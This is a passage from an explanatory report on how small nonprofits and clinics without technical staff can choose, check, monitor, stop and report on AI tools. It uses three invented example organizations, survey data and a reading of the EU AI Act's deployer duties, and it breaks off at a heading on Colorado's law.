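# Oversight of AI tools by organizations without technical staff

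## Small organizations, the AI tools they use, and what oversight consists of

Human oversight of AI means choosing an AI tool, checking its output, monitoring its performance over time, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. The companies that build AI systems do some of this before releasing a product. Lawmakers increasingly expect the organization that uses the product to do the rest and to put a competent person in charge of it. A bank or a large hospital can give this work to an existing department. A food bank, a rural clinic or a tenants' union usually has no such department, and often has no staff who know how an AI system works internally. Whether these organizations can oversee their tools depends on what the work consists of and which parts of it require technical training.

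The deployer is the organization that uses an AI tool under its own authority. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the tool (the term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is "provider"). The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the tool, who in a small organization nearly always also has another job.

### Three example organizations

The three organizations below are invented, though their tools are ordinary enough.

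A housing charity has 12 staff, none of whom can program, and far more applicants than homes to offer. It pays for a scoring tool that reads each application and ranks applicants by estimated need, and its caseworkers start at the top of the list.

A clinic has two doctors, a nurse and a receptionist. It uses an AI note-taker, which listens to consultations and drafts the medical record, and a triage tool, which sorts patients' messages by urgency. Note-takers are much more common than triage tools. *AI Governance & Organizational Readiness* (Loeffler and Lee, 2026), a set of training slides for health centers in New York State, reproduces a 2025 survey of community health centers in which note-taking came up 38 times and the category that includes triage came up five times.

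An advocacy group for immigrants' rights runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions about visas, work permits and hearings at any hour, and no staff member reads its answers before visitors do.

*Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) describes two real counterparts. Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing nonprofit with about 60 staff, uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant for administrative tasks and grant applications, which is much less risky than ranking applicants. The National Domestic Workers Alliance launched Ask Aya, a multilingual chatbot that informs domestic workers about their rights and pay, in 2025. Ask Aya deletes its data after a week and hands the conversation to a human at certain points. The alliance had a foundation grant and two consultancies to help it design those safeguards, but the invented advocacy group has neither.

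### The five jobs of oversight

Oversight of AI consists of five jobs, done at different times and with different knowledge. People who ask whether a nurse or a caseworker is "qualified" to oversee AI tend to treat these jobs as one.

Before using a tool, the deployer has to decide which one to buy, if any. This means judging whether AI suits the task at all, whether the vendor's accuracy claims hold for the people the deployer serves, and whether the contract is acceptable.

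The daily part of oversight is checking individual outputs. Someone looks at a score, draft note or answer and decides whether to accept it. Rejecting or changing the output is called an override. This check can prevent harm only if a person sees the output before it takes effect, which does not happen with a public chatbot.

Monitoring results over time means looking at many outputs together, because some faults do not show in any single case. For example, the scoring tool might rate people who apply in Spanish a few points lower than people who apply in English. Each score would look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would show only if somebody sorted a few hundred decisions by language and compared the scores. Monitoring also lets a deployer notice drift, a change in performance that happens because the vendor has updated the tool, the staff have started using it differently, or the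 cases have changed.

Stopping the tool can mean setting it aside for an afternoon or ending the contract. Either way, someone has to decide to do it and know how, and the organization needs another way to do the work. For example, if a clinic turns off its triage tool on a Monday morning, it still has to sort the weekend's messages.

Reporting faults means telling the vendor, and sometimes a regulator or the people affected, what went wrong in enough detail for them to act. A small organization sees few cases, but a fault it notices may well be affecting every other customer of the same vendor.

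| Job | Housing charity | Clinic | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Ask whether the vendor tested the scores on similar applicants | Try two note-takers on a week of consultations | Decide which topics the chatbot may answer |
| Checking | Reread a file whose rank looks wrong | Correct the draft note before signing it | Read transcripts after the fact |
| Monitoring | Tally a year of offers by language, disability and family size | Count urgent messages that the triage tool marked as routine | Track wrong answers by topic |
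| Stopping | Go back to ranking by hand | Have the nurse sort the messages | Take the chatbot offline and post a phone number |
| Reporting | Send the vendor the badly scored files, names removed | Tell the vendor which drug name the note-taker keeps mishearing | Tell the vendor, and warn visitors where it can reach them |

Loeffler and Lee divide the work similarly. In their slides, they treat vendor evaluation, performance monitoring and incident handling as separate areas, call for human review of all AI outputs, and recommend suspending a tool that endangers patients before investigating what went wrong. They assign these tasks to a governance committee, a system administrator, an ethics officer and staff "champions". The schedule includes real-time error logs, monthly counts of overrides and quarterly audits for bias. Loeffler and Lee allow that in a smaller organization one person may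 hold one or more of these roles. In the two-doctor clinic, that person would be one of the doctors, who would have to audit a tool they had chosen themselves while also seeing patients.

### Three things that "expertise" can mean

Technical expertise is knowledge of how AI systems are built, tested and measured. It lets someone recognize when an accurate figure is misleading. If three in every hundred messages to the clinic are urgent, a triage tool that labels every message "routine" is 97% accurate, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the tool is useless because it misses every urgent message.

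Domain knowledge is knowledge of the work the tool is used for. For example, a caseworker knows that a certain phrase in a landlord's letter means the family will have to leave their home within days, regardless of the score the tool gives them, and a doctor remembers what the patient said.

Oversight also depends on the authority to act, which people often leave out when they talk about expertise. An overseer with this authority can overrule an output, switch off a tool or refuse to renew a contract without waiting for a superior's permission or risking their job. This authority is not strictly a form of knowledge, but an overseer who can see that a tool is wrong and cannot do anything about it provides little oversight.

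A person can have technical expertise, domain knowledge or authority without having the other two. An engineer at the vendor may have plenty of technical expertise and no idea what the landlord's letter means. A receptionist at a big hospital may be sure that the triage tool has misjudged a patient but have no authority to act on it. Small organizations usually lack technical expertise, but the same person often has both domain knowledge and authority. The director of the housing charity, for example, knows many of the applicants, signed the contract, and could drop the scoring tool this afternoon.

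How much a lack of technical expertise matters probably depends on the oversight task. Checking a draft note seems to depend mostly on domain knowledge, and stopping a tool mostly on authority. Choosing and monitoring tools seem harder without some technical expertise, since both involve judging evidence about accuracy. Wong and colleagues argue that frontline staff do not need to be AI experts to shape responsible choices about AI, and that they are often the best people to identify the most important risks. Their argument is persuasive for decisions about what to use AI for. It does not follow that the same staff will notice a wrong score when they are tired or rushed, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

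### Where nonprofits stood in 2026

In the summer of 2026, NTEN, a nonprofit that trains other nonprofits in technology, and the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for the same sector, ran one of the larger recent surveys, covering 917 staff and executives. Of the 723 who answered a question about frequency, 45% used AI at work daily or more and about 74% at least weekly, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Nonprofit AI Use Is Outrunning Nonprofit AI Rules* (2026). Formal arrangements for that use were much less common. Among roughly 400 executives, 39% said their organization had written guidance on safe use (Wong and colleagues print 38%), 42% said it had named a person or group responsible for AI oversight, 18% said it trained staff to use the tools well, and 17% said it had a budget for AI. Of the 340 people who answered a question about planning, only 8% reported a formal plan for the next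 year or two.

Wong and colleagues report that 34% of respondents named a lack of staff capacity or time to learn as a barrier, 29% a lack of clear policies, governance or strategy, and 27% cost. The shortage of time is a particular problem for oversight, because most of the five jobs take hours from the same few people. Respondents might welcome more rules, since 62% of the 260 who answered said that clear guidelines would significantly help them use AI with confidence.

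The figures in NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026) come from people who chose to take part, and those interested in technology had more reason to do so. According to its opening page, the questionnaire was open to anyone who works inside a nonprofit or foundation, including several staff from the same organization. Most questions were optional, and respondents were offered a prize draw for a professional certificate or a place at a technology conference. The percentages often count people rather than organizations, and executives made up over 40% of the sample, surely far more than their share of the sector's workforce. The figures for use are most likely too high. Those for guidance and named overseers may be too, since an organization whose staff fill in a long questionnaire on AI governance has probably given the subject some thought.

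Namaste Data's *AI Equity Project 2026*, a second survey of similar size, had bleaker results. The third annual round of the consultancy's study, it gathered responses from 880 organizations, mostly in the United States and Canada, between May and July 2026. Nearly 70% reported some use of AI, but only 12% said organization-wide practices or expectations guided it. The gap between that 12% and NTEN's 39% may be due to wording, since an organization can have a written policy that doesn't guide anyone. Only 21% had a formal process for deciding who would be accountable if AI caused harm. Another 21% were still designing one, and 20% said accountability remained unclear.

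A small organization's authority to stop an AI tool is less useful if nobody has settled who should exercise it. The director of a 12-person charity can stop a tool, but a caseworker who doubts its scores may assume that someone else is looking into them. Settling who is responsible takes no technical expertise, but monitoring the tool is harder. The share of respondents who had difficulty measuring the impact of AI rose from 35% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, and Namaste Data writes that organizations are still learning to distinguish increased output from improved outcomes.

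However, small differences between years are weak evidence of a change in AI use. Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness*, a summary of the project's 2025 round, puts use at 76%, six points higher than the 2026 figure. It is more likely that different people answered than that nonprofits gave up AI within a year.

Vendor surveys deserve more suspicion. Virtuous' *What the 2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report Reveals* reports that 92% of nonprofits use AI but only 7% use it strategically enough to see real impact on their mission. Virtuous sells fundraising software, so it stands to benefit from a finding that nonprofits have AI but need help with it. However, its finding that 47% have no AI policy is roughly similar to NTEN's.

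The headline figures from 2026 also do not separate small organizations from larger ones, so the housing charity may be rather different from the average respondent. NonProfit PRO's *2025 AI Benchmark Report*, based on an earlier survey of more than 1,300 nonprofit professionals, gives an adoption rate of 66% for organizations with budgets over $1 million and 34% for smaller ones.

### Where community health centers stood

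Community health centers are US clinics that provide primary care to underserved patients and charge on a sliding scale. Their national association, NACHC, counted 1,496 of them, with more than 32.5 million patients, in *AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), a letter to the federal government. That is an average of over 20,000 patients per organization, so the typical center is far bigger than the invented clinic. The clinic's two doctors will probably have more trouble with anything a health center finds difficult.

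The most detailed evidence on what these centers can do comes from a survey in the summer of 2024, which Hurlbert and Flowers (2025) wrote up for the association in *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment*. It drew 349 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 23%. Thirty-two percent agreed that their center had sufficient resources to evaluate machine learning and predictive models, and 56% disagreed. Nine in ten said that a lack of technical or staffing capacity to manage such tools was a challenge, and 58% called it a major one. Two thirds said that vendors do not provide the information a center needs to make decisions about the tools, though more of them rated this a minor challenge than a major one.

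The true position may be worse than the survey suggests. In federal data for 2023, the median health center had about two full-time IT staff, while the centers that answered the survey reported a median of four people supporting health IT. The two sources may define staff differently, but the better-staffed centers seem to have been the ones that replied. IT staff may also lack expertise in AI, since someone who maintains the laptops and the record system may never have tested a predictive model.

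These centers do, however, have experience with measurement. In the same survey, 94% said they used health IT to track quality measures, and 83% rated their ability to use data to improve services as good or excellent. Their yearly report to HRSA, the federal agency that funds them, must include how many patients have high blood pressure and how many of those have it under control, broken down by race and ethnicity. A center that can monitor blood pressure results over time has at least some of the habits it would need to monitor a triage tool, provided it can get the data.

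Nobody has a full count of AI use in these clinics. The health IT questions in HRSA's *2025 UDS Reporting Tables*, the form for that compulsory report, do not cover AI. The 2024 survey found that 19% of centers used generative AI, such as note-takers or chatbots, and another 33% planned to within a year, so its figure for use is surely out of date. NACHC plans a yearly survey on AI, but as part of a partnership with the record-software vendor eClinicalWorks, which the vendor announced in *A Partnership for the Future of Community Health Centers*. eClinicalWorks' *AI for Every Practice* describes the company's survey of 887 health workers at its own 2025 customer conference, a friendly audience for a software company.

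Surveys that do not recruit people through an interest in AI tend to find less AI use. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) used a general survey of US businesses that ran from 2023 to 2025. Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff*, which seems to draw on the same study, reports that 8.7% of outpatient and ambulatory care organizations used AI in 2025. CAQH, a health industry body, found 22% among smaller medical practices that year and 34% among large ones. Differences in what counts as "using AI" must explain part of the gap, since a practice manager may not think of a feature inside the billing software as AI.

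### AI that nobody chose

All five jobs depend on the organization knowing it has an AI tool, but often it never decided to get one. In a March 2025 letter, NACHC told the government that health centers had no clear criteria for vetting AI products, and that some reported AI arriving by default inside Microsoft and Zoom software, which made it difficult to standardize what staff use. A center in that position skipped the job of choosing because the tool came with a software update, not because the center was careless.

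Cost also pushes organizations toward AI that is free or comes with software they already have. In Namaste Data's survey, 36% of nonprofits got their AI through free or consumer accounts and 29% through existing software subscriptions, while 10% had a grant for it. At 22% of organizations, staff paid for tools themselves. Some health centers prefer built-in AI. Slides from a 2026 training series by CHCANYS, the New York association of health centers, recommend tools built into a vendor's existing products because they cost less to set up and simplify contracts. The center in the example used the AI in its record system and the Copilot assistant under its existing Microsoft license. This is sensible for an organization with no technical staff, but it means that the vendor it picked years ago for record-keeping is now, in effect, choosing its AI.

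Built-in tools can also be harder to stop. In the 2024 health center survey, 57% of respondents said that lacking direct access to the record system's controls for turning on or managing such tools was a challenge, and 40% said the same of being unable to get data from that system to evaluate a model. If the clinic's triage tool were a feature of its record software, the doctors might have the authority to switch it off but no way to do so themselves. They would have to call the vendor and wait, or ignore the rankings and have the nurse read every message.

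The director may not know about tools that staff bring in themselves. If a caseworker at the housing charity has been pasting applicants' letters into a free chatbot to summarize them, the chatbot is influencing decisions about who gets a home, and nobody is monitoring it. Wong and colleagues suggest that leaders start with an inventory of where AI already affects their organization. In a charity of 12 people, that could take one staff meeting, as long as people feel safe admitting what they use.

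## What the EU AI Act asks of an organization that uses AI

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It binds deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their tool's output in the EU. Most duties on deployers were due to start in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them and rewrote others. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old wording beside the new.

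The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers any system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside inspection under certain EU product laws, including the law on medical devices. Article 6(2) covers any system whose purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, public benefits and migration. Vendors can exempt some Annex III systems that do only minor tasks.

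### The duties in Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text of the twelve paragraphs that set out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. We assume for now that the housing charity's scoring tool is high-risk.

The charity must take measures to follow the instructions for use, in which the vendor states the tool's purpose, limits, accuracy and oversight measures. If the instructions restrict the tool to applications written in German, caseworkers should not give it machine translations from Arabic. Following them takes careful reading and some discipline, but little technical expertise if the vendor has written them clearly.

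The organization must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define "necessary". In a 12-person charity, the director can easily overrule any score. Support presumably includes time away from casework, which is harder to provide when the charity is already short of staff.

To the extent that the charity controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A caseworker can judge relevance, for example by spotting that an income figure predates a job loss. Representativeness is a statistical idea, and its meaning is not obvious for a tool that reads one application at a time. This duty probably requires technical expertise, or at least a vendor who explains what to look for.

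The monitoring duty is the most demanding. The charity must monitor the tool according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, report what it finds to the vendor. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool. It must also inform, without undue delay, the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator that enforces the Act.

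An organization must immediately report a "serious incident" to the vendor first, and then to any importer or distributor and the authority. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Ranking housing applicants from one ethnic group lower without good reason could qualify, because EU law bans racial discrimination in access to housing. Suspending the tool requires only the power to do so, and reporting requires little more than a clear description, but noticing the discrimination is much harder. An overseer who never compares results across groups may never have a "reason to consider" that anything is wrong.

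A charity that wants to make this comparison may need data on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let deployers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige anyone to look for bias. To use the data, the charity would have to show that no other data would do, protect the records with measures such as pseudonymization (replacing names with codes), control who sees them, and delete them afterwards. No "other parties" may have access, which seems to rule out sending the records to an independent consultant. A contractor working under the charity's instructions might not count as another party.

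The remaining duties are mostly clerical:

- The charity must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. With a tool that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the logs and has a matching duty to keep them.
- Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.
- Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, so housing applicants would have to know about the scoring.
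- Deployers must cooperate with the authorities and, where privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment, use the vendor's information to prepare it.

Only public bodies have to register their use of a system in the EU database.

Article 26 covers four of the five jobs of oversight but barely addresses the fifth, choosing a tool. It doesn't require deployers to test the tool on their own cases, which is called a local evaluation. Under the Act, the vendor must prove accuracy by testing the system and assessing its conformity before selling it. This spares small deployers a job that is hard without technical expertise, but nobody has to check whether the scores work for this charity's applicants before the caseworkers start using them.

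### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 places its duties on the vendor. Under Article 14(4), the vendor must provide a high-risk system to the deployer in a form that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". One of them concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

| What the vendor must enable | In the housing charity | What it mainly takes |
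|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the vendor tested the scores only on city residents, and notice when scores suddenly rise | Technical expertise, plus domain knowledge |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score can still be wrong | Basic AI literacy |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means twice the need of a 40 or only a higher rank | Some technical expertise, or a clear explanation |
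| (d) Decide not to use the tool, or override or reverse its output | Move a family up the list after reading the landlord's letter | Domain knowledge and authority |
| (e) Interrupt the tool with a stop button or similar procedure | Turn off scoring and rank by hand | Authority |

Only item (a) clearly needs technical expertise, though a caseworker may still be the first to notice that the top of the list looks odd. Item (b) is easy to satisfy formally, since an on-screen warning makes people aware of automation bias, but it may not make them resist it. Items (d) and (e) suit a small organization fairly well because the people who know the cases often have the power to act.

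### Whether the Act assumes in-house expertise

The words "competence" and "training" in Article 26, together with item (a) above, might suggest that every deployer needs technical staff to comply with the Act. If so, most small organizations could not lawfully use a high-risk system.

Several other provisions count against this reading. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the vendor indicates. Article 14(3) allows the vendor to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 9(5) requires vendors, when they reduce the risks of using a system, to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, so a vendor that sells to 12-person charities should expect overseers who cannot program.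 Article 26(2) requires oversight by "natural persons" but does not require them to be employees, so a charity could probably appoint someone from outside, as long as that person has the authority to act.

Article 26(3) lets the deployer choose how to carry out a measure, but not skip it. Suppose the vendor's instructions tell customers to calculate every quarter how many urgent cases the tool ranked too low, broken down by language. The charity may decide who does the calculation and when, and may pay someone to do it, but it must get it done. If the vendor instead builds the calculation into the product and shows the result with a plain explanation, a caseworker can do the monitoring.

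The Act does not assume in-house technical expertise, but it depends on the vendor to make that expertise unnecessary. The same charity could therefore be competent to oversee one scoring tool and not another. A vendor worried about liability might also list every precaution it can think of, including some that no small customer could carry out.

The Commission still has to explain what competence means in practice. The amended Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26 and to pay particular attention to the needs of small enterprises and local public authorities.

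### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 comes closest to requiring organizations to evaluate a tool before adopting it. Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty falls on public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, so a tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device is not covered.

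A housing charity may well count as a private organization providing public services, since Recital 96 of the Act lists housing, healthcare and social services as areas where private bodies provide them. The duty is less likely to reach a charity that houses people entirely with donations, but the Act has no precise test.

The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the tool, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the tool may affect, what specific harms those groups face, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Caseworkers could write most of this. The specific harms are the hardest part to describe because the charity has to combine its knowledge of applicants with the vendor's information on accuracy.

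The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must develop. The questionnaire may come with an automated tool to help fill it in. It must let deployers refer to a data protection impact assessment or copy in relevant parts, a change the European Union made in July 2026 to reduce duplicate paperwork.

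Article 27(2) may help small organizations more than the template does, because it lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. Twenty charities with the same scoring tool and similar applicants could presumably start from one good assessment. The risk is that they all adopt the vendor's version without checking whether their applicants are in fact similar, which only they can do. A deployer that finds any part of the assessment out of date must update it.

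### AI literacy before and after July 2026

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers every AI system, whether high-risk or not. AI literacy means the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks.

Until July 2026, Article 4 required vendors and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people it will be used on. But the article now states that they don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.

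The European Union explained in a recital that stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organization, and that data indicated it added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller enterprises. The new Article 4 also requires the Commission and member states to support vendors and deployers, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

For the three example organizations, the new duty is light. An hour of training staff on what the chatbot gets wrong, repeated when the tool changes, would probably count as a measure, though it may not make them better at catching errors. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the overseer of a high-risk system still needs the necessary competence and training. A charity that reads only about the softer Article 4 could easily miss this requirement.

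### Which of the example tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, show how the Commission reads the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the vendor sets through its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If those materials present the tool as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat it as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use. According to the Annex III part of the Commission's draft, a vendor also cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to approve its output.

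#### The housing charity's scoring tool

This tool is high-risk if the charity allocates homes for a public authority. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers tools that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, notes that this point applies to use by public authorities or on their behalf. The European Commission reads "on behalf of" to include private organizations to which an authority has outsourced the work. One example in the Commission's *Essential Services* is a tool that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, income, household size and similar facts.

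If the charity instead owns its homes and pays for them with donations, point 5(a) does not seem to cover its work. But the vendor may sell the same tool to city housing offices. The tool's intended purpose would then include a listed use, and since the classification applies to the system rather than the customer, the Article 26 duties might apply to the charity anyway. The Commission's examples do not include such a case, so the charity would have to ask the vendor how it has classified the tool.

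The vendor could not use the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically evaluate them from their personal data, and a tool that scores applicants' need does this.

#### The clinic's note-taker and triage tool

An ordinary note-taker is probably not high-risk. No entry in Annex III covers drafting a medical record. The European Commission's closest example is a tool that transcribes and summarizes a conversation between a benefits caseworker and an applicant. That tool falls under the Article 6(3) exemption as long as the caseworker is present and can check the summary. A note-taker could become high-risk if the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, because the software might then be a medical device.

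The triage tool is harder to classify. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers the sorting of emergency calls and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and is not limited to public authorities. The Commission's examples include tools that prioritize patients in emergency departments and chatbots that assess the urgency of messages to mental health crisis services. The entry does not cover appointment scheduling, partly because scheduling does not relate to life-threatening emergencies. The clinic's inbox falls between these cases, since most messages concern prescriptions and appointments but occasionally one mentions chest pain. If the vendor presents the tool as a way to catch emergencies, it is probably high-risk under point 5(d).

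The Commission's triage examples under point 5(d) do not perform clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that assesses symptoms is probably a medical device. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent inspection organization, and that requirement makes it high-risk under Article 6(1). The doctors can check for this approval by looking for the notified body's four-digit number beside the CE mark, the symbol for conformity with EU product law.

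The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices and other products under Article 6(1) if product law already gives equal protection. The last provision it may limit is Article 25, so the clinic's own duties under Article 26 would remain.

#### The advocacy group's chatbot

This chatbot is almost certainly not high-risk, despite its subject. In Annex III, the entry on examining visa, asylum and residence applications covers tools for public authorities, and the entry on justice covers tools for courts and alternative dispute resolution. A nonprofit that explains the rules to the public does neither kind of work. By contrast, the European Commission considers a chatbot high-risk if it answers a benefits caseworker's legal questions about a particular application, because its answers influence an official decision.

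The group must therefore meet the literacy duty and may also have to make some disclosures. Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* says that vendors must inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, while deployers must disclose deep fakes and certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. If the group had the chatbot built for it and runs it under its own name, it may itself be the provider and have to make the vendor's disclosure.

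The Act requires no overseer, monitoring or logs for the chatbot, even though it is the only one of the four tools whose output nobody checks before people act on it. This choice makes sense if Annex III is meant to control how institutions make decisions about people, but it leaves visitors less protected if the chatbot gives them the wrong deadline and they miss a hearing.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

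The high-risk rules may be more likely to apply to a small organization's hiring than to its main work. Annex III covers tools that any employer uses to recruit and select staff. If the housing charity buys a product made for sorting job applications, it is a deployer and has the duties in Article 26. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot for the same task, it may also take on the vendor's duties.

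Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on a legal blog, gives the example of an organization that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. Many office assistants now let staff create such an agent by typing a few instructions, with no programming. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot has "modified" the chatbot's purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25,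 which may settle the question.

A provider must have a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and must also attach the CE mark and register the system. No organization without technical staff could realistically do all this alone. The original vendor normally has to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the vendor doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A small organization's safest course is to read the vendor's usage policy before giving a general-purpose tool any part in decisions about jobs, benefits or emergency care.

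### The dates now in force

At the end of 2026, the duties in Articles 26 and 27 do not yet apply to anyone. For Annex III systems, they start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties could therefore start on either date for the clinic's triage tool, depending on which category it falls under. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and some member states had not yet set up the authorities they need.

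Article 111(2) also exempts "operators" of a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date from the Act's rules, unless the system's design later changes significantly. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers. According to a recital in the 2026 regulation, the exemption depends on when the vendor first put that type and model on the EU market, not when each customer bought it. If the vendor sold its first copy of the scoring tool in October 2027, the charity could apparently buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26. The bans on certain AI practices would still apply.

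As an exception, vendors and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exception probably covers a scoring tool that the vendor also sells to city housing offices. It is less clear whether it covers a tool sold only to charities that work for cities, since Article 111(2) does not contain the phrase "on behalf of".

The exemption also depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Vendors update AI tools frequently, often without telling customers much about what changed. A charity cannot tell from using a tool whether an update ended the exemption, so it would need the vendor to tell it.

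### Size, fines and nonprofits

Article 26 has no exemption for small organizations. A charity with 12 staff has the same duties as a ministry, apart from those that apply only to public bodies. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, but this doesn't cover a volunteer who uses it for the charity's work.

Most of the relief for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) benefits vendors. They can submit simplified technical documentation, meet parts of the quality management rules more simply and get priority access to the AI Office's sandbox, a supervised program for testing new systems. Small deployers get help with AI literacy and perhaps advice from national authorities. Lawmakers seem to have thought of small organizations mainly as companies that build AI.

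The main exception for smaller organizations concerns fines. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the limit is whichever is lower, so an SME with a turnover of €1 million would face a maximum of €30,000, about the cost of a part-time caseworker. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category. These fines do not apply to breaches of Articles 4 and 27, but member states may set their own penalties for those.

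Whether a nonprofit counts as an SME is less certain. The amended Act takes its definition from a 2003 Commission recommendation, which sets a limit of 250 staff and limits on turnover or assets. All three example organizations would easily fall within these limits, but an SME must also be an enterprise, which the recommendation defines as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form. A clinic that charges patients and a charity that collects rent probably qualify, but an advocacy group that is funded by donations and gives free advice may not.

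However, the Act refers only to the article of the recommendation that contains the size limits, not to the one that defines an enterprise. A donation-funded group could therefore argue that it only has to meet the size limits, but the definition still uses the word "enterprise", and the 2026 regulation does not mention nonprofits in this context. If the argument failed, the least commercial organizations would face the highest maximum fine. A regulator would be unlikely to fine them anything close to €15 million, since the Act requires penalties to be proportionate.

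## How other laws treat users of AI who lack expertise

The EU AI Act lowers the fines for small deployers but leaves their duties unchanged. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to adjust the duties by exempting small organizations, expecting less of organizations with fewer resources, or defining what a human reviewer must know and be able to do. Colorado has tried all three within two years.

### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

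In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management program, complete yearly impact assessments and publish a statement about the systems they used. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from all three requirements if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the vendor had disclosed, and passed on to consumers any impact assessment the vendor had given them.

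The exemption was partial. Small deployers still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, tell people when a system would help decide something important about them, and offer an appeal. The law therefore excused the housing charity from work that needs technical expertise, but not from work a caseworker could do. The charity's applicants would have had to rely on the vendor's assessment of whether the scores were fair, and the vendor might never have tested the tool on people like them.

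The law never took effect, so this approach was never tested in practice. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27 of that year. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

The new law has no exemption for small businesses, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. It also covers nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. But it no longer requires anyone to run a risk management program or complete an impact assessment. In effect, this gives every deployer the relief that the legislature had once reserved for small ones.

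### What Colorado requires from January 2027

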